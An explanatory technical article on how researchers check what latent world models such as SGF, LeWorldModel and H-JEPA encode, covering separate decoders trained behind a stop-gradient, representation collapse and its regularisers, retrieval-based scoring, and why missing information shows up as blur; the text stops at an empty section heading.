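# Checking what a latent world model has learned without pixel reconstruction: separate decoders, imagined rollouts and t-SNE plots

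## Why is it hard to see what a latent world model has learned?

A world model is a neural network, or a small set of them, that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, build world models so that the agent can practise or plan in them instead of in the real environment, where every step takes time. A *latent* world model predicts a short list of numbers computed from the game screen or camera image, instead of the image itself. This saves a great deal of computation, but anyone who inspects the predictions sees only numbers rather than a picture of what the model expects to happen.

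The video game Pong will serve as an example. The agent moves the right-hand paddle, the computer moves the left one, and a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. The first to 21 wins, so the agent's result, its points minus the computer's, lies between −21 and 21. *Simple, Good, Fast* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2025) presents a latent world model called SGF, which was tested on Pong and 25 other Atari games. SGF's *encoder* takes the four most recent colour frames, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. Each frame is 64 by 64 pixels, and the encoder turns the four frames' 49,152 numbers into a list of 512, called the *latent*. The *dynamics model* takes a latent and the agent's recent actions and predicts the latent for the next time step.

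Feeding the dynamics model its own output produces an *imagined rollout*. In the notation of Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a rollout starts from one real observation $o_1$ and then runs on predictions alone:

$$\hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and from the second step on, the hat marks a latent that was predicted rather than encoded from a real frame. SGF trains its policy, the network that picks actions, on imagined rollouts ten steps long. LeWorldModel (LeWM) plans by rolling out hundreds of candidate action sequences and favouring those whose last predicted latent is closest to the latent of a goal image. *LePlanner* (2026) presents a controller that also works by comparing latents, and describes its objective as a distance "between vectors no one can look at". None of SGF's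 512 numbers is labelled "ball", and a latent that no longer contains the ball looks much like any other.

### What reconstruction gives, and why researchers drop it

Many world models avoid this difficulty because they contain a decoder, a network that redraws the observation from the latent. DreamerV3 is the best-known example. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) penalised it for errors in redrawing its input, and this reconstruction loss trains the encoder as well as the decoder. The trained decoder can then also turn the model's predictions into images. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five frames from a maze and the actions that would follow, and decoded the next 45 frames from its predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists both uses of a decoder, providing a training signal and making imagined trajectories visible.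 Balestriero and LeCun (2025) point out in *LeJEPA* that the network must recover the original input from the latent, so the loss also forces the latent to be informative.

Robine and colleagues object that the loss in models of this kind treats all pixels equally, including fine detail and noise that are irrelevant to the task. In Pong, the ball covers only a handful of the 4,096 pixels in a frame, so a decoder that leaves it out still has a very low loss. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) measured the effect on play in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their Pong agent averaged 14 points when it played from real frames and −8 when it played from frames that a standard autoencoder had compressed and reconstructed. Weighting the reconstruction error towards the pixels that influenced the agent's choices raised the average to 4. It returned to 14 only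 when they also penalised reconstructed frames if the agent responded to them differently than to the originals.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) took five world models trained with image losses, including DreamerV3, and let an independently trained Pong policy play inside each one. Balls disappeared, reversed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off the paddles. When an extra reconstruction penalty was added on the ball's pixels, policies trained inside four of the five models scored between 5.8 and 12.0 points more in the real game. This partly supports the complaint about pixel counting, but the best of these policies still averaged −1.0, and the policy trained in the fifth model stayed at the minimum of −21. Lu and colleagues could spot the missing balls without training a separate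 decoder because these models already produce images.

Dropping the reconstruction loss can also have practical benefits. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, replaced DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with one that compares latents with image features. Their version trained 1.59 times faster and did markedly better on control tasks with very small target objects, where they argue that reconstruction uses capacity on the background. Maes and colleagues did the opposite, adding a reconstruction loss to LeWM. Its success rate on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, fell from 96% to 86%. The spread between training runs was 2.8 points without the loss and 7.5 with it, so the drop is only suggestive. *DINO-WM* (2024) reports a similar effect when a decoder's errors are used to train the dynamics model. Researchers who drop the loss but still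 want pictures therefore train a separate decoder, whose errors don't affect the world model.

### Why predicting latents is not enough

Without reconstruction, something else has to make the latent informative. An obvious option is to encode two consecutive frames and train the dynamics model to predict the second latent from the first latent and the action. Low prediction error doesn't guarantee an informative latent, because training adjusts both networks, and the error can fall because the predictions improve or because the target becomes easier to predict. For example, if the encoder outputs the same 512 numbers for every frame of Pong, the dynamics model can output those numbers whatever the action, and its error is zero even though the latent contains no information about the frame.

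This failure is called *complete collapse*. *iQRL* (2024) defines it as $e(o) = c$ for every observation $o$, where $e$ is the encoder and $c$ is a fixed vector. In *dimensional collapse*, the latents still vary, but only within a lower-dimensional part of the latent space. This can happen even when training prevents complete collapse. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) describes an image model that was explicitly trained to push the embeddings of different images apart, yet those embeddings did not vary along some directions of their 128-dimensional space.

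A dimensionally collapsed Pong latent might encode only the height of the agent's own paddle, which is easy to predict from the actions, and omit the ball. Statistics such as effective rank estimate how many directions the latents use, but a low count is not in itself a fault. *iQRL* notes that researchers often want a lower-dimensional representation. The state of a Pong game can be described with perhaps six numbers: two paddle heights, two coordinates for the ball and two for its velocity. Latents that use only a few of 512 directions could therefore represent the whole game, provided those directions encode these numbers.

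Collapse is easy to produce. *LeWAM* (2026) compares LeWM on Push-T with and without the term that guards against collapse. A linear model reading the latents explained 95% of the variance in the object's state with the term and none without it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that removing the term also hurt planning. Success fell from 49.3% to 2.0% on Push-T, under training and planning budgets where even the intact model does far worse than the 96% that Maes and colleagues report. On TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, it fell from 98.0% to 41.3%. The TwoRoom result shows that a planner using a badly damaged latent can still reach a fair number of easy goals, so a middling success rate does not identify the fault. Prediction error does not identify it either, because it is very low in a collapsed model.

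### How SGF keeps its latents apart

SGF takes its safeguard from VICReg, a method for learning from still images. A further network, the projector, expands each latent of 512 numbers into an embedding $z$ of $D = 2{,}048$ numbers, and a predictor $h$ estimates the next embedding $z'$ from $z$ and the action $a$. The loss for learning representations is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\eta}{D}\,\lVert h(z,a) - z' \rVert^2 + \mathrm{VC}(Z) + \mathrm{VC}(Z')\right]$$

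where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over recorded transitions, $\eta = 12.5$ sets the weight of the prediction term, and $Z$ and $Z'$ are whole batches of current and next embeddings. Before encoding, SGF shifts each frame at random by up to three pixels and varies its intensity. The prediction term is the one that Robine and colleagues credit with *temporal consistency*, the property that successive observations have similar latents. The other part works against collapse:

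$$\mathrm{VC}(Z) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[\rho\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Cov}(Z)_{jj}+\varepsilon}\right) + \nu\sum_{k\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(Z)_{jk}^2\right]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(Z)_{jj}$ is the variance of feature $j$ across the batch, $\mathrm{Cov}(Z)_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$, and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ keeps the square root well behaved. The variance term, with weight $\rho = 25$, is zero as long as a feature's standard deviation is at least about 1 and grows as the feature approaches a constant. The covariance term, with weight $\nu = 1$, penalises features that move together. (The paper's table of settings swaps the two Greek letters.)

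The variance and covariance terms are both necessary. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) explains that a representation can collapse even when every dimension varies a lot. If all 2,048 features were copies of the paddle's height, for example, the variance term would be perfectly satisfied, but the covariance term would be very large.

SGF applies its penalties to the embeddings, while the policy and the imagined rollouts use the latents. The penalties still guard against complete collapse, because a constant latent would give a constant embedding. They protect less well against dimensional collapse, because a nonlinear projector can spread a few directions of the latent over many uncorrelated features.

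A separate transition network, not the predictor $h$, generates the rollouts. It learns behind a *stop-gradient*, an operation that blocks a loss from changing the parameters that produced its input. The transition network's errors therefore do not train the encoder, but errors in predicting rewards and the ends of episodes do. In Pong the reward is a point won or lost, so the encoder may learn to represent the ball partly because this helps predict the score.

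### How LeWM keeps its latents apart

LeWM learns from recorded frames and actions alone, with no rewards. It belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn by predicting one embedding from another. Its encoder turns a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into a latent of 192 numbers, and its loss has two terms:

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

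The first term in LeWM's loss is the squared error between the predicted and the encoded latent of the next frame. The second, with weight $\lambda = 0.1$, is a regulariser that Balestriero and LeCun introduced. It pushes a batch of latents $Z$ towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. LeWM has no stop-gradient, so both terms shape the encoder.

SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization) treats the latents in a batch as a cloud of points in 192 dimensions. It draws 1,024 random lines through the space and projects every point onto each line. A statistical test then scores how far the projected points on each line depart from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the penalty is the average score. The method relies on the fact, proved by Cramér and Wold, that two distributions are the same if their projections match along every possible line. SIGReg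 penalizes both complete collapse, where all the points land in the same place on each line, and flattening, where the points are too narrowly spread along some lines.

Balestriero and LeCun also justify this shape by proving that, when the later tasks are unknown, an isotropic Gaussian minimises the expected error of simple predictors fitted to the latents. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that in practice SIGReg does not reach this target, partly because the term that aligns embeddings works against it. They studied image encoders and not LeWM, but the regulariser is the same, so LeWM's latents may not be Gaussian even though the loss favours it. LeWM does worse than competing methods in TwoRoom, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the target suits this environment badly because it has far fewer than 192 dimensions of real variation.

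SGF's penalties and SIGReg keep latents spread out, but they don't refer to a ball, a block or anything else in the scene. What the latents encode depends on the data and on the other terms of the loss.

### Models that need only get the values right

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. MuZero's internal state is trained to predict the reward, the value (the reward to expect from here on) and the policy. As Schrittwieser et al. explain, the state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, nor match the true state of the environment. The model should instead satisfy *value equivalence*, meaning that a trajectory through the model should earn the same total reward as the corresponding real trajectory from the same starting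 point.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea exact. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

that is, the expected immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the next state $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they yield the same updates for all of them. Enlarging the sets leaves fewer models that qualify, until only a perfect description of the environment remains. With small sets there is a lot of freedom. A value-equivalent model of Pong could discard the colour of the paddles without any loss, and a decoder that drew them in the wrong colour would have revealed no defect.

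In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) reserve the name JEPA-WM for models whose dynamics learn only from prediction in embedding space, distinguishing them from MuZero and the Dreamer series. LeWM fits that description except for its regulariser. SGF falls between the two groups because its encoder also learns from rewards.

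Someone inspecting such a model wants to know three things. The first is whether the latent contains the information the task needs, which in Pong means the ball's position and direction as well as the paddles. The second is whether the dynamics model preserves that information over time, so that after thirty predicted steps the ball is still there and has bounced where a real one would. The third is whether the latent space is usefully arranged, with neighbouring moments of play close together and, for a planner like LeWM's, distances that reflect how far the agent is from its goal.

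## How does a separate decoder turn latents back into pictures?

The most direct way to check whether a latent contains information about the ball is to train a separate decoder to redraw the frame from it. If the decoder consistently draws the ball in the right place, that is evidence that the latent encodes the ball's position, even though the encoder was never trained to reconstruct frames.

### The procedure

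Each training step starts from a batch of recorded observations. The encoder turns them into latents, which pass through a stop-gradient to the decoder. The decoder turns each latent into an image of the same size as the observation. The program then subtracts the real image from the decoded one, pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the decoder's weights to make this average smaller. In pseudocode:

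```
for o in batches of recorded observations:
    z = encoder(o)
    update the world model with its own loss   # skip this line if the model is frozen
    picture = decoder(stop_gradient(z))
    error = mean((picture - o)^2)
    update only the decoder to reduce error
```

The effect of the stop-gradient follows from the chain rule. Let $e_\theta$ be the encoder with weights $\theta$, and $d_\phi$ the decoder with weights $\phi$. The error for one observation is $L = \lVert d_\phi(z) - o \rVert^2$ with $z = e_\theta(o)$, and its gradient with respect to the encoder's weights is

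$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_\phi}\,\frac{\partial d_\phi}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The stop-gradient treats $z$ as a constant, so the last factor is zero and the pixel error does not change the encoder. The gradient for $\phi$ does not contain that factor, so the decoder trains normally. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder would shift towards storing whatever lowers the pixel error, and the pictures would no longer show what the original model had learned. Maes and colleagues tested this change by adding a reconstruction loss to LeWM.

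Even with a stop-gradient, the decoder can slightly affect the encoder's training. Many training programs cap the overall size of the gradient across all the weights an optimiser handles, so if one optimiser handles both networks, a large decoder error can shrink the encoder's update. Giving the decoder its own optimiser or training it after the world model is finished avoids this problem.

Some models have an extra stage between the latent and the picture. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compute a compact latent from the features of a large pretrained image network, whose weights stay fixed. A linear map recovers those features from the latent, and a decoder used only for visualisation turns the recovered features into an image. Only the image decoder is separate in the sense used here, because the linear map's errors help to train the latent. If an object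 is missing from the picture, the compression to the latent may have lost it, or the pretrained network may never have encoded it. Decoding the original features as well as the recovered ones would help to tell these cases apart.

### An early example with evolved networks

Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, applied the procedure to an encoder that had never learned to reconstruct frames. Their agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks. Its encoder compressed each 64-by-64-pixel frame into 32 numbers, a recurrent network served as memory, and a small linear controller steered, accelerated and braked. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier built an agent from the same parts, but they trained the encoder to reconstruct frames and the memory to predict the encoder's next output.

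Risi and Stanley dropped both of these objectives and used a genetic algorithm that selected agents only by their driving score. They kept the better half of each generation of 200 agents and filled the remaining places with copies whose weights they altered with random noise. After 1,200 generations, the best agent averaged 903 points, compared with 906 for Ha and Schmidhuber's agent.

Risi and Stanley then fixed the weights of a champion's encoder and trained a decoder on frames that a random driving policy had collected. The decoder could redraw different stretches of road, but not with an encoder from the first generation, whose weights were still random. They took this as a sign that evolution had found a way to compress useful information. They added that a low reconstruction error does not explain how the agent uses the code to drive.

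The comparison with a random encoder makes the result much more convincing, because it suggests that the decoder could not produce the right road without a suitable code. But the decoder had about 3.6 million weights, nearly five times as many as the encoder, and trained for only 100 iterations. If a random encoder's codes differ only slightly from frame to frame, a decoder may need much longer to learn to use the differences. The experiment therefore shows that evolution made the information easier to extract, but it does not show that the random codes lacked it.

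### Training alongside the model or afterwards

Risi and Stanley decoded a finished network, but a decoder can also learn while the world model is still changing, as SGF's does. Robine and colleagues start training after the first 5,000 of 100,000 environment steps, during which the agent acts at random. The decoder adds 19% to the runtime, or about 17 minutes on top of the hour and a half SGF normally takes to train on one A100 graphics processor.

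The difficulty is that the latents keep changing while the decoder learns. Robine and colleagues point out that SGF's transition network has moving targets, because the encoder that produces them is still learning. The decoder's inputs change for the same reason. Suppose the 40th number in the latent at first rises and falls with the ball, and later the ball's height is spread over ten other numbers. The latent contains the height throughout, but the decoder will draw the ball in the wrong place until its weights adjust. A poor picture halfway through training may therefore be due to this delay.

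Training the decoder after the world model removes the lag. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) freeze the trained world model and then encode every frame of a data set that they kept out of its training. They train their decoders on these fixed latents, usually for 25 passes through the data. For a navigation task called FourRoomDistractors, they used 60 passes through 160,000 recorded steps in batches of 128, or 75,000 updates. That is 750 times as many as Risi and Stanley's decoder received, if their "iteration" means one batch. They set aside another 40,000 steps for evaluation. Held-out frames matter because a large enough decoder could memorise its training frames, and its pictures of them would then overstate how much information the latents contain.

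Training the decoder afterwards requires only the frozen encoder and some images, so it is easy to inspect a model that someone else designed. For instance, *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows decoded latents from LeWM, which it uses as a baseline for its planner.

A decoder trained after the run shows only the final state of the encoder, whereas one trained alongside it can reveal a failing run early enough to stop it. A researcher who wants a reliable history can save copies of the encoder during training and later train a new decoder for each copy, using the same number of updates each time. This takes more computation, but differences between the pictures then come from the encoders. For LeWM, Maes and colleagues trained one decoder during the run to show how reconstructions of real frames developed, and another afterwards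 to draw imagined rollouts.

### Why missing information comes out as blur

Even a perfect decoder trained on squared error will draw blurred pictures if the latent leaves something open. Consider all the frames that share a latent $z$, and let $m(z) = \mathbb{E}[o \mid z]$ be their average, taken separately for each pixel. For any decoder output $d(z)$, write the difference $o - d(z)$ as $(o - m(z)) + (m(z) - d(z))$ and square it. The cross term has an average of zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out, and this leaves

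$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert o - d(z)\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert o - m(z)\rVert^2 \mid z\right] + \lVert m(z) - d(z)\rVert^2$$

The decoder does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero only if $d(z) = m(z)$, so the average image gives the lowest error.

Suppose the ball in Pong is one white pixel, with value 1, on a black court, with value 0, and the latent fits two ball positions equally well. A decoder that always draws the ball in one of them makes no error half the time. The other half, it makes a squared error of 1 at each position, so its average total error is 1. Leaving the ball out also gives an error of 1. Drawing a half-bright ball in both positions gives $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, the minimum.

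With $n$ equally likely positions, the best picture contains $n$ balls of brightness $1/n$, and the error is $1 - 1/n$. At ten positions, the balls form a faint smear. At a hundred, each ball has 1% of its proper brightness and the court looks empty. A smeared ball and a missing ball can thus be two degrees of the same fault, in which the latent does not fix the ball's position precisely enough. A decoder trained on absolute error would output each pixel's median instead of its mean. The median is black unless the ball covers that pixel more than half the time, so the ball would disappear with only three equally likely positions.

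In practice, few frames share exactly the same latent, but neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the decoder also averages over frames whose latents are close together. The average depends on which frames the decoder trained on, since these determine how likely each ball position is.

Blur can come from either term of the equation. The first term measures the blur that arises because the latent does not distinguish between frames that differ. The second measures how far the decoder falls short of the best possible picture because it is too small or undertrained. A larger decoder or more training can reduce only the second. When Zhang and colleagues decoded a robot model's plans, the pictures grew blurrier along the rollout, which they attributed to the decoder's limits. They may well be right, but information lost from the latents would produce the same blur,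 and only a better decoder on the same latents could separate the two explanations.

### Scoring reconstructions by retrieval

A blurred reconstruction may still show which frame it came from, so Robine and colleagues score SGF's decoder by how often its reconstructions can be matched to their originals. They encode 512 observations, decode the latents, and compute the mean squared error between each reconstruction and every real observation in the replay buffer, the store of everything the agent has seen so far. A reconstruction counts as correct if its original is among the $k$ observations with the lowest error. The top-$k$ accuracy is the share of the 512 reconstructions that are correct, and they plot it for several values of $k$. With 100,000 observations in the buffer, a decoder whose output was unrelated to its input would reach a top-10 accuracy of about 0.01%.

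The accuracy depends on how many frames share a latent. Suppose that $n$ frames share one, that the decoder outputs their average, and that no other frame in the buffer is closer to this average than they are. Only one of the $n$ frames can be the nearest, so if each is the original equally often, the top-1 accuracy is $1/n$. The top-$k$ accuracy is $k/n$, up to a maximum of 1. A steep rise in accuracy with $k$ therefore suggests that the latent narrows the original down to a few frames but doesn't identify which one it is.

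Top-1 accuracy is not very informative by itself because, as Robine and colleagues note, observations in the buffer can be very similar or even identical. During the pause between points in Pong, no ball is on the court, and if the paddles stay still, the same observation enters the buffer repeatedly. If there are five identical copies, a perfect reconstruction is equally close to all of them, and a program that breaks ties at random picks the copy that counts as the original only one time in five. A flawless decoder then has a top-1 accuracy of 20% and a top-5 accuracy of 100%. Near-duplicates are even more common because consecutive SGF observations share three of their four frames, so a slight blur in the reconstruction is enough to make a neighbouring observation the closest match.

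A high top-5 or top-10 accuracy is good evidence against complete collapse, since a constant latent would yield the same picture every time. It is weaker evidence that the latents encode the ball. If a reconstruction shows both paddles and the score correctly but omits the ball, every candidate frame with a ball on a clear part of the court incurs roughly the same small penalty, so the ranking depends on the paddles and score. If few frames in the buffer share that combination, the original will still be among the ten nearest. A stricter test would rank the original against copies in which only the ball has moved.

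The accuracy also depends on the decoder. Robine and colleagues describe the layers of SGF's other networks but not the decoder's, so it is hard to judge how much a larger decoder would improve the score.

### Drawing an image from 192 numbers

LeWM's decoder has a harder task than SGF's because it must produce a 224 by 224 colour image, or 150,528 numbers, from a vector of 192. Maes and colleagues divide the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide and high. Each of the 196 patches has its own *query*, a list of numbers that the decoder learns during training and then uses for every image. The queries pass through several layers of cross-attention, in which each query collects information from a set of other vectors, weighted by relevance. Small networks between these layers process each query further. A final linear map turns each query into the 768 colour values of its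 patch.

The queries in this decoder have only one vector to attend to. Attention weights add up to 1, so that vector gets a weight of 1 whatever the query is, and every patch receives the same information from it. The decoded patches differ because each has its own learned query. In Push-T, for example, the vector has to encode the block's position and angle in its 192 numbers, and the decoder has to work out from these whether a given patch contains a corner of the block. Encoders that keep a separate vector for every image patch make this easier, because the position of each vector already indicates where things are.

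*LeWorldModel* is slightly inconsistent about the decoder's input. The main text describes it as the latent, but the appendix describes it as the summary vector from the encoder's last layer, which another small network projects to give the latent. Both have 192 numbers, but the planner compares latents, so a picture decoded from the summary vector could show a detail that the projection removed and the planner cannot use. LeWM's predictions are also projected latents, so a decoder for imagined rollouts has to work with those.

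Maes and colleagues show reconstructions of the same kind of scene from successive stages of training. The early reconstructions mainly reflect slow features, which change little between frames, while the later ones recover the whole scene. They conclude that the latent gradually comes to encode the information needed to reconstruct the scene, even though it is not trained with a reconstruction loss. They also note that earlier work on joint-embedding architectures had reported the preference for slow features.

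LeWM's loss probably explains this. A feature that hardly changes is easy to predict, because its next value is almost the same as its current one. SIGReg also requires latents to vary across a batch, so encoding something that looks the same in every frame doesn't help. A feature that differs between episodes but stays nearly constant within each one, such as the position of a block the agent hasn't touched yet, satisfies both terms of the loss. The agent's own position changes all the time, and predicting it requires the dynamics model to learn what the actions do.

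However, part of the change in the pictures may come from the decoder. If it was trained alongside the encoder, it was also nearly untrained when it produced the early pictures. A new decoder quickly learns the average image but takes longer to learn where to place small moving objects, so its first pictures would lack these objects even if the latent already contained them. Training a new decoder on each saved copy of the encoder, with the same amount of training each time, would show how much of the progress comes from LeWM.

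Zhang and colleagues found independent evidence that the preference for slow features is real and can persist. They trained LeWM on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. They report that the encoder kept information about the scene, which is constant within an episode, and discarded information about the moving arm. The resulting plans were no better than leaving the arm still. Performance improved markedly when they added a loss for recovering the robot's action from two consecutive latents, which requires the latents to encode the arm.

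### One decoder for each level of a hierarchy

H-JEPA stacks up to four world models, and Zhang and colleagues use separate decoders to see what information each one keeps. The lowest level is a LeWM model. Each higher level computes its latent from the latent below and predicts twice as far ahead. In the simulated environments, one prediction covers 5 steps at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. A planner can then set a rough course at the highest level and work out the detailed movements at lower levels.

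After freezing the whole hierarchy, Zhang and colleagues encode each frame at every level and train a separate decoder for each level. The decoders follow LeWM's design, with 256 queries and four cross-attention layers. Because the decoders for one environment share a design, frames and training schedule, differences between their pictures should mostly come from differences in the latents.

In FourRoomDistractors, the agent steers a red dot through four connected rooms, while a blue dot moves by itself and jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. In the pictures decoded from levels 1 to 3, the blue dot fades from level to level while the red one remains visible. In Visual AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, the pose of the legs becomes less distinct but the robot stays in the right place. Small networks trained to read positions directly from the latents show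 the same pattern. The blue dot's position and the state of the robot's body become harder to recover at higher levels, but the agent's position remains easy to recover.

This fading is what the averaging result predicts. A level-2 latent $z^{(2)}$ is computed from the level-1 latent $z^{(1)}$ of the same frame and from nothing else, so

$$\mathbb{E}[o \mid z^{(2)}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[o \mid z^{(1)}] \,\middle|\, z^{(2)}\right]$$

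The equation means that the best possible picture from level 2 is an average of the best possible pictures from level 1. If level 2 no longer encodes where the blue dot is, the average spreads the dot over all the places it might be, and the dot disappears like the Pong ball with a hundred possible positions. The equation also provides a check on the decoders. No level can contain more information about the frame than the level below it, so if a higher level's reconstructions have a clearly lower error on new frames, the lower level's decoder needs more training.

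Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of detail to how far ahead each level predicts. The prediction error also trains the encoders, so they tend to keep features that remain predictable over that distance. The blue dot's path is fairly predictable over 5 steps, but within 40 steps the dot has usually jumped. In Push-T and in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the parts of the scene change at more similar speeds and the higher levels discard little, so adding levels does not automatically cause the loss of detail.

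In AntMaze, the encoder receives 27 measurements of the robot's joints and body along with the camera image, and both go into the level-1 latent. The clearly drawn legs in the level-1 pictures may therefore come partly from the joint measurements, so they do not show that the model learned to detect the legs in the image.

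## What does a good or bad reconstruction prove?

If a decoded picture has the ball in the right place, a decoder could recover the ball's position from the latent. This doesn't prove that training put that information there, or that the latent encodes the ball itself, since the decoder may have inferred the position from something else. When the ball is missing from the picture, the latent may still encode it, because a poor decoder can fail to recover information that is there.

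### A good picture from an untrained network

A network with random weights can preserve an image well. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017), He, Wang and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier VGG16, one trained and the other with random weights. They froze each copy and trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from the output of a given layer. The decoder for the random copy learned faster and produced better reconstructions. At deeper layers, the error on new photographs rose steeply for the trained copy but slowly for the random one. The researchers suggest that learning to classify makes the network discard details that don't affect the category. With AlexNet, an older classifier, the difference between the two copies was very small.

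The size of VGG16's layers probably explains much of this. A photograph in these experiments consists of 154,587 numbers. The first group of layers turns it into 3.3 million, and the fifth and last group still outputs 115,200. A random transformation that keeps so many numbers will rarely give two different photographs the same output, so a decoder can learn to undo it. World models compress much more. SGF's encoder outputs one number for every 96 that enter it, and LeWM's outputs one for every 784. Random weights should lose more information at these rates, which fits Risi and Stanley's failure to decode roads from an untrained encoder with 32 outputs. But they trained their decoder for 100 iterations, while He and colleagues allowed up to 200,000, so the two experiments differ in training length as well as compression.

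It is therefore hard to guess how well an untrained encoder would do in a particular game. The state of Pong is about six numbers, and 512 random mixtures of pixels might well preserve all of them. In that case, a good reconstruction from SGF's latent would show that the ball's position is recoverable, but not that SGF's loss was responsible. Training can even make an encoder worse. In a simple linear test, *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) found that random projections scored higher than the features of a trained variational autoencoder, whose score fell to zero as the noise increased.

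### When the decoder is to blame

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, found that a decoder produced poor pictures from latents that contained nearly all the information it needed. Their encoder and decoder were both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then encoded segmentation masks, street scenes redrawn so that a flat colour marks each kind of object. The decoded pictures were poor, as if the encoder could not represent masks. But when they trained another decoder on masks and kept the same encoder, the pictures almost matched the originals.

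The method used to invert the features also matters. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder for each layer of AlexNet and found that colours and the rough positions of objects survived even in the last layers. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had earlier inverted such features by searching for an image that reproduced them. Their pictures were sharper, but for the higher layers the colours and positions were completely wrong. From those pictures alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that AlexNet discards colour.

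A single decoder that recovers the ball's position on new frames is enough to show that the position is recoverable, but however many decoders fail, a better one might still succeed. Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, overlook this. They trained a decoder to redraw faces from a language model's internal states, got pure noise, and concluded that the states contain approximately zero recoverable visual information. The same kind of decoder drew clear faces from the codes that enter the language model, so it can draw faces, but the states may hold the information in a form that a decoder would need more training or a different design to recover.

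Some lost information cannot be recovered, however. In an example from *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), shrinking an image erases the difference between buildings in good and bad condition, so no decoder can tell them apart from the small image. Removing a whole group of houses, by contrast, leaves a trace in the small image, and any decoder whose output is consistent with its input will produce something similar there.

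The same reasoning suggests a test that needs no decoder, which is to encode two Pong frames that differ only in the position of the ball. If the latents are identical, the encoder has lost the difference and nothing downstream can restore it. If the latents differ, the information is still there, although the difference may be too small for the dynamics model or the policy to use.

### A lost ball that scores 30 decibels

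A reconstruction can also have a low error and still lack the one thing that matters. Suppose that a black frame of 64 by 64 pixels contains a white ball of four pixels. The ball is equally likely to be in any of 100 places, none of which overlap, and the latent does not record which. A decoder trained on squared error outputs the average of the possible frames, so the best it can do is to give all 400 possible ball pixels a brightness of 0.01, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The total squared error is then

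$$4\,(1-0.01)^2 + 396\,(0.01)^2 = 3.96$$

and dividing by the 4,096 pixels gives a mean squared error (MSE) of about 0.00097. Researchers often convert this error into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

so each additional 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller error. The picture without a visible ball scores about 30 dB, which would be respectable for a compressed photograph.

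A black picture scores only 0.04 dB less than the best picture. A decoder that drew a sharp ball in one of the 100 places at random would score 27 dB, because it would usually be wrong both where it drew the ball and where the ball was. Leaving the ball out therefore scores better than guessing its position. The missing ball shows up only when the error is measured on the four pixels it should occupy, where the best picture has a mean squared error of 0.98, against 1 for a black one.

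*IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of how well video models understand physics, describes a failed reconstruction by Cosmos, a model that can redraw the frames it receives as well as those it predicts. In one video, Cosmos stopped redrawing a ball properly after a few frames, even though the ball was still visible in the input. *IntPhys 2* suggests that the component that compresses the video dropped the ball because it was so small, but calls this explanation speculative.

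### Detail that comes from the decoder

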